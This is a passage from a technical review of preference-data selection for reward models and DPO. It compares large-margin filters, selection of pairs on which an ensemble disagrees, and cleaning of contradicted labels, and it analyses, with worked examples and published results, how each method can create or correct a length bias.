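Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also favour easy pairs. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half. A low loss means the signed implicit margin is large and positive. They averaged each pair's loss over different splits, then trained on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest averages. This performed much better than ordinary DPO.

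The researchers attribute the improvement to the limits of the model rather than to errors in the labels. In a separate experiment with a smaller dataset, larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not prevent the loss in performance, so mislabelling did not seem to be the main cause. But flipping would help only if most of those labels were wrong. If a third were wrong, flipping would correct that third and make the other two-thirds wrong. The researchers themselves found likely labelling errors among the very hardest examples.

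In the 2026 workshop paper *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to settle the question by treating a reward model as an oracle whose scores are the truth. Easier pairs gave better results for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning, especially with small language models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or exceeded training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. The advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the scores.

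This design isolates the effect of difficulty, but if the oracle's scores define quality, the filter cannot favour length over quality. Added noise does not change this unless it is related to length. The result therefore supports keeping only large-margin pairs when a developer has an unbiased scorer, but gives little information about doing so with a biased one.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, calculated with a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO. They argue that the size of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the margin, so pairs with small margins have the most effect on training. But a mislabelled pair also produces a large update, so the argument depends on accurate labels.

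They tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. On all four of their main datasets, the small-margin subset gave a higher overall score than a random 10%, but the full dataset scored higher still on three of the four. The largest loss was in reasoning. With the Skywork dataset, accuracy on reasoning pairs was 61.4% for the small-margin subset and 83.5% for the full data. Gao and colleagues saw a similar loss after removing hard pairs. Their Mistral model scored 14.5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO, though adding another 10% of the data raised the score to 28.6%.

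The results conflict most sharply on HH-RLHF, which both groups used. Lin and colleagues found that training on small-margin pairs produced reward models worse than chance. In an additional experiment by Qi and colleagues, training on small-margin pairs gave a score of 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for random pairs. The two groups used different scorers and test sets, and they treated the margin's sign differently. Qi and colleagues ranked pairs by signed margin, so their selection begins with the pairs on which the scorer most strongly contradicts the label. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

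*Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports that hard examples give the largest gains in reinforcement learning, but it measures a prompt's difficulty by how well the base model answers it over several attempts. A hard prompt can still have two responses of very different quality, so the paper is less relevant to filtering by margin than its title suggests.

### Whether the gains come from length

Most of these results are benchmark scores, which can rise because a model's answers are better or because they are longer. AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, helps separate these two causes. It gives both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if differences in length didn't influence the judge. The table compares these rates for models trained with DPO.

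| Selection | Raw, all pairs | Raw, selected | Controlled, all pairs | Controlled, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, easiest 50%, Mistral | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, easiest 50%, Llama 3 | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, smallest 10%, UltraFeedback | 16.8% | 19.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, smallest 10%, Skywork | 17.5% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 20.6% |

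Most of the improvement that Gao and colleagues report remains after controlling for length, so longer answers cannot explain all of it. But the raw rates rose more than the length-controlled ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. They suggest a bias in the data may be responsible.

It is not clear that the filter created this bias. When Gao and colleagues divided the pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups, the difference in length between winner and loser did not vary significantly between the groups. Training on easy pairs may just strengthen a preference for length that was already in the data. However, a few examples from their smaller dataset suggest that the filter does affect style. In the three easiest pairs, a concise winner beats a rambling response full of giggles and exclamations. In the hardest pairs, the winners are verbose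 and cluttered, so removing them removes exceptions to the pattern that concise responses win. Six or so examples cannot show how common this is, but they illustrate how the same filter could favour short responses in one dataset and long ones in another.

Qi and colleagues tested length more directly by training a reward model on the 10% of Skywork pairs with the longest responses. It scored 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for pairs with small margins, so length alone cannot explain the benefit of their method. But they selected these pairs by the total length of the two responses, whereas collider bias concerns the difference in length between them. The selected pairs could include two long responses of equal length, which provide no evidence about whether longer responses win.

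Their length statistics are more useful for this purpose. Losing responses were on average 280 tokens longer than winning ones in the full Skywork dataset (2,337 against 2,057) and 308 tokens longer in the selected pairs (2,506 against 2,198). The normal model predicts an increase for a scorer that favours length, but this one is very small. With accurate labels and the scorer Q + 0.5L, the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins would all have a shorter winner, because the scorer can contradict the label only when length outweighs quality. In the real data, the losers' extra length was about 14% of the winners' length both before and after selection. Either this scorer hardly favoured length, or most of its disagreements with the labels had other causes.

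Lin and colleagues did not control for length, so their win rates could include a benefit from longer answers. They also tested their reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and for certain personality traits and signs of risky behaviour. The results varied a lot with the size of the subset, but overall the large-margin models favoured responses of these kinds less than the models trained on random subsets did. This is evidence that, at least for sycophancy, a margin filter does not always make a reward model worse.

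### A length skew in selected data

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* provides the most direct evidence that a biased scorer changes the lengths of the selected responses. Each pair in its main dataset, derived from UltraFeedback, is labeled for only one of four aspects: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The researchers trained reward models for all four aspects. For each pair, they measured the score gap between winner and loser on each of the three unlabeled aspects, rescaled each gap to lie between −1 and 1, and added up the results. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest totals.

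The method is therefore a signed margin filter with several scorers. It favours pairs in which the other aspects support the label. The paper describes this as keeping the pairs with the most negative "preference divergence", which is the same total with its sign reversed.

They compared the lengths of winning and losing responses under several selection strategies. Two of them, a filter based on a single reward model for all the data and the fine-grained method without its length correction, strongly favoured pairs in which the winner was much longer than the loser. (These descriptions come from the plot captions. The plots label the two strategies A1 and A2, but the main text uses those labels for two unrelated strategies, which keep the pairs with the highest and middle values of preference divergence.) The corrected method produced a smaller skew. The same pattern appeared in three versions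 of the dataset with different amounts of conflict between aspects.

The corrected and uncorrected methods start from the same pool and use the same selection rule, so the difference between them must come from the scorers. This fits the causal diagram. The plots show that the filter changed the length gap, but a longer winner is not necessarily a worse one. Because the plots do not show how length relates to quality in the selected pairs, it is unclear how much of the change is a false association.

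The effect on the trained models is less clear. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset:

| Training pairs | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| 30% chosen with a single reward model | 19.6% | 23.3% |
| 30% chosen with the dataset's aspect ratings | 18.9% | 25.4% |
| 30% chosen with corrected aspect reward models | 21.0% | 26.1% |

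The filter with a single reward model did better than the ratings-based filter before controlling for length, but worse afterwards. This suggests that the length skew in its selected data carried over to the answers of the model trained on that data. The two filters also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

Removing the length correction from the fine-grained method is a cleaner test. An AI judge compared the results with ordinary DPO, on a scale where 1 means parity and higher is better. The method scored 1.19 without the correction and 1.24 with it. With only 20% of the pairs, it scored 1.14 without the correction and 1.15 with it. Both differences are smaller than the typical variation across the five test sets. The researchers note that this judge tends to reward longer answers, so its scores may understate the harm from removing the correction.

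A narrower experiment removed only the length penalty from the scorers' training. The raw AlpacaEval win rate of a Qwen model trained on the filtered pairs fell from 13.8% to 11.7%, still above the 9.3% from training on every pair. On a second dataset, HelpSteer, the rate for Llama fell from 7.6% to 6.9%, compared with 5.6% for all pairs. Filtering improved the win rate even without the penalty, so a higher benchmark score after filtering does not show that the scorer was free of length bias.

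## Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

A large-margin filter keeps pairs that are easy for a scorer to rank. Before paying for labels, developers often do the reverse and send raters the pairs on which several reward models disagree, because those labels should improve the models most. This selection can fill a dataset with pairs in which the better response is shorter. But if the raters judge fairly, the same pairs can correct a reward model that overvalues length.

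### Measuring disagreement

The developer trains several reward models, together called an *ensemble*, which differ in their random starting points or in the data they see. Each model votes for the response it scores higher. If a share p of the models votes for the first response, the disagreement is

p(1 − p).

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measure disagreement by the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that prefer the first response. The variance is 0 when the models are unanimous and reaches a maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. With three models, a 2–1 vote gives about 0.22. *AERO* (2026) uses the entropy of the votes instead, which ranks pairs of responses in the same order.

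Counting the models' votes ignores how confident each model is. If half the models give the first response a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%, the vote is evenly split, even though all the models predict nearly the same probability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring disagreement as the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is close to zero for such a pair. The variance is large only when some models clearly favour one response and others clearly favour the other.

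### From video clips to language models

The idea of choosing examples on which a committee of models disagrees dates from the early 1990s. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to human preferences in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. An ensemble of three reward models evaluated ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see, and people compared the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it impaired performance in some tasks.

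Shin and colleagues later compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random, using recorded robot and traffic data and simulated labels. They focused on five tasks in which a good reward function mattered. Disagreement did better on four of them, including a maze where it scored 93.5 and random selection scored 78.2 (100 is the result with the true reward). On the traffic task, random selection scored higher, 110.1 to 89.0.

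Results for language models have been mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which ensemble-based selection did no better than random selection. One suspected reason is that all the reward models came from the same language model and so made similar errors. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports that active selection greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but that the results depended heavily on the selection rule. Its best rule picks responses by their probability of being the best one, rather than simply choosing the most uncertain pair.

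Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in labels. Their language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and 100 ensemble members determine which two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary training with 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the models continuously as labels arrived. A reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices.

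### Two scorers that differ over length

An extreme case shows how selecting for disagreement can link quality and length. In the normal model of the quality gap Q and the length gap L, suppose an accurate scorer uses Q alone, while a length-biased scorer uses Q + L. The developer selects the pairs on which the two scorers favour different responses.

The scorers disagree only when the longer response is worse and the length difference outweighs the quality difference, reversing the biased scorer's ranking. This happens in exactly a quarter of pairs, because the lines Q = 0 and Q + L = 0 cross at 45 degrees and the two regions between them cover 90 of the 360 degrees around the origin.

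The table compares these disputed pairs with the pool, with the pairs on which the scorers agree, and with a mixture that has three random pairs for every disputed one. The effect of length is again in units of measured quality.

| | Pool | Disputed | Agreed | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 50% | 0% | 67% | 37.5% |
| Correlation of Q and L | 0 | −0.83 | 0.22 | −0.16 |
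| Effect of length | 0 | −3.36 | 0.23 | −0.17 |

A reward model trained on the disputed pairs alone could predict every label by choosing the shorter response. In the mixture, the random pairs weaken this pattern but do not remove it. Discarding the disputed pairs as unreliable would cause the opposite problem, since the longer response is better in two thirds of the remaining pairs.

Whether the longer response is better or worse in disputed pairs depends on the scorers' biases. If both favour length, but to different degrees, the longer response is worse in every disputed pair. If both penalise length to different degrees, the longer response is better in every one. If one uses Q + L and the other Q − L, they disagree whenever the length gap is larger than the quality gap, and the longer response is better exactly half the time.

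### When the disputed pairs help

The filter uses only the responses, so by the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues it does not change how raters would label any pair. If the raters judge quality alone, each label is sound evidence that the shorter response is better. The harm occurs when a reward model cannot measure quality accurately and uses shortness as a substitute.

These labels are useful corrections for a model that already overvalues length. Suppose a reward model starts with the scores of the length-biased scorer, Q + L, and trains on honest labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. The label on every disputed pair contradicts the model's ranking. In the first training step, a disputed pair reduces the weight on length by about 4.3 times as much as a random pair does, on average. Random pairs correct the model only because a quarter of them are disputed, since the agreed pairs, taken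 together, increase the weight on length very slightly.

Whether disputed pairs correct bias or introduce it depends on the bias already present, the share of disputed pairs, and how well the model measures quality. In the earlier set of pairs with far-apart scores, length had an effect of 0.24. Replacing part of that set with disputed pairs reduces the effect, which reaches zero when they make up 49% of the data. Above that share, the model penalises length. If the other pairs come straight from the pool, there is no length bonus to correct, so any share of disputed pairs produces a penalty. If the model measures quality perfectly and its fitted curve matches how raters choose, the share of disputed pairs does not need to be balanced in this way.

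Updating the ensemble also limits the distortion. If the biased scorer uses Q + bL, it disagrees with the accurate one on a share arctan(b)/π of pairs, which is 25% when b = 1, 15% when b = 0.5 and 3% when b = 0.1. As new labels reduce the bias, the scorers rarely disagree over length, and the developer's budget goes to other disagreements. A developer who chooses every pair at the start, before the ensemble can learn from new labels, keeps collecting evidence against length after the bias has gone. Mixing in random pairs or reweighting the chosen ones also reduces this risk.

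### Biases that every scorer shares

Disagreement among scorers cannot reveal a bias they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. Suppose every scorer adds the same bonus to long responses. The scores would be identical if long responses really were better by that amount. No calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality.

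A shared bias can still affect which pairs the developer selects. Suppose each scorer's margin is Q + 0.5L plus its own random error. The votes are most likely to split evenly when Q + 0.5L is near zero. Selecting for split votes therefore resembles keeping pairs with close scores, where the shorter response is better more than half the time. Accurate labels on these pairs would show that the scorers overvalue length, even though the votes do not.

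### Tests against random selection

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several selection rules on responses from 30 language models. One rule, InfoMax, chooses the two responses whose predicted chance of winning is most uncertain, according to an ensemble. An AI judge supplied the labels. These are the improvements over the starting model, on scales where 1 is a perfect score:

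| Selection rule | Reward model | Language model trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for language models as noise. By that standard, uncertainty selection did no better than random selection for reward models and did worse for DPO. DeltaUCB selects pairs that might have a large quality gap. This gives a clearer training signal but carries the risks of a large-margin filter.

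In a smaller test, Afrin and Shihab trained a language model with DPO on responses to either high-disagreement or random prompts. Selecting for disagreement improved the average score by 0.023 over three paired runs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069. The labels came from the ensemble's own average scores, so they could not correct a bias that its members shared. Afrin and Shihab warn that high-disagreement prompts or responses may be longer. They list a comparison with length-matched data as a necessary control but have not run it.

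*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison in online DPO, where the language model being trained writes the responses. It uses prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and six judges: three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. In each setting, the same judge labels the pairs and measures how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model. The table shows some of these win rates, each averaged over three runs.

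| Task | Judge | Language model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

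Random selection had a higher average than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability, but it was not reliably safer than random selection. In the Gemma example with the Beaver judge, random selection reduced accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The average loss reflects severe failures in some runs. But when Llama was trained on DeBERTa's labels to follow instructions, active selection lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average and random selection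 raised it by 1.1.

These runs also show how poorly a judge's labels can track response quality. While Gemma trained on Beaver's labels, its average response to a set of test prompts shrank from 206 characters to zero, yet its win rate rose above 70%. Training on disputed pairs cannot correct errors when the labels are this poor.

However, the experiment does not test selection by disagreement. The method first picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are most unpredictable, then takes the pairs with the *largest* implicit reward margins from those prompts. This second stage uses one model's scores, not an ensemble's votes. If those scores favoured length, it would tend to select pairs in which the longer response is better, the opposite of the two-scorer example. *CoAct* (2026) describes a two-stage method from the same line of work that instead takes the pairs whose order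 the model is least sure of. The results of Oh and colleagues are therefore evidence against this form of active selection, but provide little evidence about selecting pairs by p(1 − p).

### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Active selection can also expose errors in an AI judge that a developer would not notice on random pairs. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyse this problem. Let δ be the judge's probability of choosing the first response minus the probability for the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Let X be the difference between the responses in some feature, such as length. The average of δ × X, called b, measures whether the judge's errors favour that feature. Selection changes it as follows:

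b(selected) = b(reference) + average of (ω − 1) × δ × X.

The average on the right is over the reference pairs, and ω is how common a pair is in the selected set relative to the reference set. Even if b is zero for the reference pairs, selecting some pairs more often than others can make b nonzero in the selected set.

In the two-scorer example, suppose an AI judge's choices don't depend on length, but it picks the worse response 10% of the time. On random pairs, half of its mistakes favour the longer response and half favour the shorter one, so b is zero for length, and a developer who checked the judge on these pairs would find no length bias. In the disputed pairs, the worse response is always the longer one, so every mistake favours the longer response. Here ω is 4 for disputed pairs and 0 for the rest, which gives b ≈ 0.11.

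Du and colleagues propose Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design, a method that accounts for the judge's errors when choosing pairs. It models the judge's log-odds as the human log-odds plus a term for the judge's biases. On some pairs, a change in the human reward and a change in the judge's biases would have nearly the same effect on the label, so the label provides little information about human preferences. The method gives these pairs less weight. It also prioritises errors in the reward that would most change the final language model's behaviour.

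Tests of the method used Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges and 15 labelling budgets. The method reduced the average loss from acting on the learned reward by 29.1% compared with a design that ignored the overlap between human preferences and judge habits when choosing pairs. Both designs used the same final estimation method, so the difference came from the choice of pairs. The method needs trusted human labels and past comparisons to learn the judge's habits. If it learns those habits poorly, it can perform worse than the design that ignores the overlap.

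## Removing or flipping labels that a reward model contradicts

A developer can look for labelling mistakes by comparing each label in a dataset with a reward model's prediction. If the two conflict, the developer drops the pair or swaps its winner and loser. This works well against random errors. But a reward model that favours long responses tends to contradict correct labels when the shorter response won, so the cleaned data can exaggerate how much people prefer long responses.

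### From suspicious labels to cleaning rules

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried an early form of this cleaning in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the data each time, and averaged the ten signed margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on those labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, but on 96% of the 500 with the highest.

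A reward model trained only on the lowest tenth of pairs, or on the next tenth, did worse than guessing. Flipping the labels in those groups improved accuracy. However, GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so if it and the reward models both preferred longer responses, that preference would also have counted as accuracy.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used a single reward model, FsfairX, to build the UltraMix dataset from five public ones. They dropped every pair whose preferred response scored below the rejected one. In four of the five datasets, only 70–80% of labels agreed with the reward model. The rest may be labelling mistakes, but a disagreement alone does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

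The first version of UltraMix also filtered by prompt quality and by the winning response's score. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of it, compared with 48.6% of its largest source by one of the paper's counts and 38% by another. Models trained on it followed instructions slightly less well, so the researchers added more such prompts. They could see this shift because they had recorded each prompt's task, but their annotations did not cover the length or formatting of responses.

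### Label and score as joint causes

If raters judge quality alone and the scorer also favours length, the causal diagram is:

quality gap → label → **kept** ← score ← length gap

quality gap → score

The filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with the reward model's scores, so being kept is a collider of the label and the scores. The filter therefore fails Bareinboim and colleagues' test for whether a distribution can be recovered from selected data.

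Removing or flipping labels that a reward model contradicts can drastically change the label probabilities. Suppose seven out of ten raters prefer a short response to a long one, but the reward model scores the long one higher. Removing the seven contradicted labels leaves three, while flipping them keeps all ten. In both cases, the share of labels favouring the long response rises from 30% to 100%.

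Once a developer has dropped or flipped every label that the reward model contradicts, anyone could reproduce the dataset's labels from the model's scores alone. The raters still influence which pairs remain if the developer drops pairs, but they have no influence if the developer flips labels.

### The example by angles

In the normal model, suppose again that the better response always wins and that the scorer uses R = Q + 0.5L. The label then acts as the accurate scorer from the earlier two-scorer example. The lines Q = 0 and Q + 0.5L = 0 cross at about 26.6 degrees, and the scorer contradicts the label in the two wedges between them, which contain about 15% of pairs. As before, the shorter response is better in all of these pairs.

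In a pool of 1,000 pairs, the longer response wins 500. The reward model contradicts 148 labels, all of which favor the shorter response. Removing those pairs leaves the longer response with 500 wins out of 852, or 59%. Flipping their labels instead gives it 648 wins out of 1,000, or 65%.

| | Pool | Contradictions dropped | Contradictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs remaining | 100% | 85% | 100% |
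| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Longer response wins | 50% | 59% | 65% |
| Effect of length, quality measured exactly | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Effect of length, quality measured with error | 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The effects of length are again in units of quality or measured quality. They come from fitting the labels, using a linear fit for the last row and an error variance of 1.

Here, dropping pairs creates a length bonus even in a reward model that measures quality perfectly. Any score Q + bL with b between 0 and 0.5 predicts every remaining label correctly, so a model that ignores length fits the kept pairs as accurately as one that weights it as heavily as the scorer does. If Bradley-Terry training starts with both weights at zero, it settles on the direction midway between these extremes, where b is 0.24. Longer training would remove this bonus if the filter had used only the scores,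 but it does not remove it here.

A scorer that penalises length has the opposite effect. With R = Q − 0.5L, the longer response wins 41% of pairs after dropping and 35% after flipping.

### Random errors and biased labels

Cleaning clearly helps when labels contain random errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that such errors are widespread in public preference datasets, whatever the source of the labels, and warns that reward models tend to memorise them.

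Suppose that 20% of labels in the normal model are wrong at random. One developer's scorer rates responses by Q + 0.5L, and another's rates them by Q + 0.5E, where E is an error with the same distribution as L but unrelated to length. Each developer drops the labels that their scorer contradicts.

| | Before cleaning | Scorer with random error | Scorer that favours length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs remaining | 100% | 71% | 71% |
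| Correct labels among them | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong labels among dropped pairs | – | 59% | 59% |
| Longer response wins | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Both scorers remove most of the label errors and make the labels equally accurate, but only the scorer with random error does so without creating a link between length and winning.

Labelling errors can also follow a pattern. Suppose the original labels come from a judge that favours length, and the scorer measures quality perfectly. The label then depends on the sign of Q + 0.5L and the score on the sign of Q, which is the reverse of the example that used angles. The labels and scores disagree in the same wedges, but now the labels are wrong and the scorer is right. The table shows how often the longer response wins in each case.

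| | No cleaning | Drop | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scorer favours length | 50% | 59% | 65% |
| Only the labels favour length | 65% | 59% | 50% |

Flipping the contradicted labels is the best treatment when the labels are biased and the worst when the reward model is biased. Dropping the contradicted pairs leaves the same correctly labeled pairs in both cases, so a developer cannot determine which case applies by testing only the kept set.

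### How Skywork-Reward-V2 uses two reward models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes an especially large cleaning project. Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. It trained eight reward models on the remaining pairs, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage combined human and AI labelling over eight rounds and produced about one million pairs. People checked labels with the help of search engines and language models to create a "gold" set. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold pairs as examples in their prompts. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and looked for new pairs similar to those it had misjudged. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs if they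 could not tell which response was better.

The second stage cleaned the remaining millions of pairs without human labelling, using two reward models. The "best" model was the first-stage model that had performed best on the gold set, and the "gold" model was trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best model's prediction matched a pair's label, the pair skipped relabelling. Otherwise, a group of language models relabelled it. A pair stayed if its original label matched the gold model's prediction and either the best model's prediction or the language models' label. The researchers also tried flipping the labels of discarded pairs and adding those pairs back.

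Every label that passed this second stage therefore matches the gold model's ranking. If that model favours an attribute, requiring a second judgement to agree can remove more pairs, but it cannot restore pairs that the gold model wrongly rejected.

To test whether the filter amplified biases, the researchers had people judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. They compared their two models with two earlier Skywork reward models.

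| Reward models used for filtering | People agree with kept label | People agree with flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Llama 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Gemma 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier models worked no better than using the better one alone, perhaps because they made many of the same mistakes, but combining the new models did help. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter "mitigates rather than amplifies systematic errors and spurious correlations".

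They also found that the benefit of flipping depended on human guidance. In a test on an earlier version of the data, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 without cleaning, 79.0 after filtering, and 83.0 with flipped pairs added. With only the best model and language-model judges, and no human-labelled examples to guide the judges, the score was 74.2 after filtering and 74.5 with flipped pairs added. Adding flipped pairs lowered the score in seven of the nine comparisons (including one before the first round) made without this guidance.

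### Whether agreement with people rules out a false association

The human judgements are good evidence that the filter usually identifies the right winner. They cannot establish the claim about spurious correlations, because those correlations depend on which pairs remain as well as on whether the labels are right. In the example with random errors, people judging quality would agree with 96% of kept labels and 59% of flipped ones whichever scorer was used, but only one of the scorers makes longer responses win more often.

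If the original labels favour length and the scorer is always right, people will agree with every kept label and every flip, but the longer response will still win 59% of the kept pairs. This could be relevant to Skywork's second stage, which used only pairs that people had not originally labelled, because AI judges often favour longer answers.

The agreement rates limit how much bias could come from discarding correctly labeled pairs. If the sample represents all 14 million discarded pairs, about 8% of their original labels, or 1.1 million, were correct. Even if the shorter response had won in every one of these, losing them from an otherwise balanced set would raise the longer response's share of wins among the 26 million kept pairs by only about two percentage points. This calculation does not limit the effect of dropping the other 92%, whose labels were wrong but whose responses could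 still have provided useful contrasts.

The RM-Bench benchmark gives more direct evidence that the finished models resist superficial style. On its hardest part, where the worse response has the more appealing style, the earlier Llama model scored 49.3%. The new 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.5%, and a version also trained on flipped pairs scored 93.5%. The normal model predicts this further gain if the original labels were biased and the scorers were mostly right. But the flipped pairs also made the dataset larger, and the improvement over the earlier model reflects the whole project, including its human labelling.

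In early experiments, the researchers found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on cues such as text format. This suggests that removing these conflicts can sometimes reduce false associations, although the researchers describe the finding as under-studied. They also acknowledge that biases in their filtering are unavoidable and that they did not thoroughly check the flipped pairs.

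*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) independently tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found that some biases remained. For school mathematics problems, the paper compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one and with a longer version of the same correct answer. The longer answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. All five models showed significant length-related biases, and several of the newer ones chose the correct answer less often when it was long.

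Fein and colleagues attribute this penalty to training data curated to remove a preference for long answers, but they did not test whether the cleaning filter contributed. A scorer that penalised length could produce such a bias, but so could other choices in building the dataset. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer stated with uncertainty.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed test distribution can show whether an attempt to remove one bias from a reward model succeeded, shifted the bias to another attribute, or overcorrected it. This holds even if the true reward is known. The theorem concerns changes to reward models, not filters on datasets, but in both cases ranking accuracy can miss a change in which attributes matter. Of the 30 published works on reducing such biases that the paper surveys, none reported enough evidence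 to confirm success.

### Comparing cleaning methods

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight of them remove or flip labels that a model contradicts, using one of four rules:

- **GPT-4o judge:** GPT-4o scores the loser higher.
- **Reward gap:** The pair has one of the lowest average signed margins, according to eight models trained on the same dataset. The cut-off is the best-performing of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
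- **Unanimous vote:** All six public reward models in a committee score the loser higher.
- **Majority vote:** More than half of the committee scores the loser higher.

The other five methods select by properties such as prompt complexity. For the main test, the researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on each version of four datasets. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's responses. Scores are comparable only within a column.

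| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
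| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs scored higher than flipping their labels in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Removal by majority vote scored highest on all four datasets and was the only one of the 13 methods to beat no cleaning on all of them. It also beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 11 of 16 cases with four other base models.

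Some results are hard to explain by label accuracy alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that the whole committee contradicted roughly halved the score, while removing every label that a majority contradicted raised it by a third. The majority rule also removes the unanimously contradicted labels, which should include the clearest mistakes.

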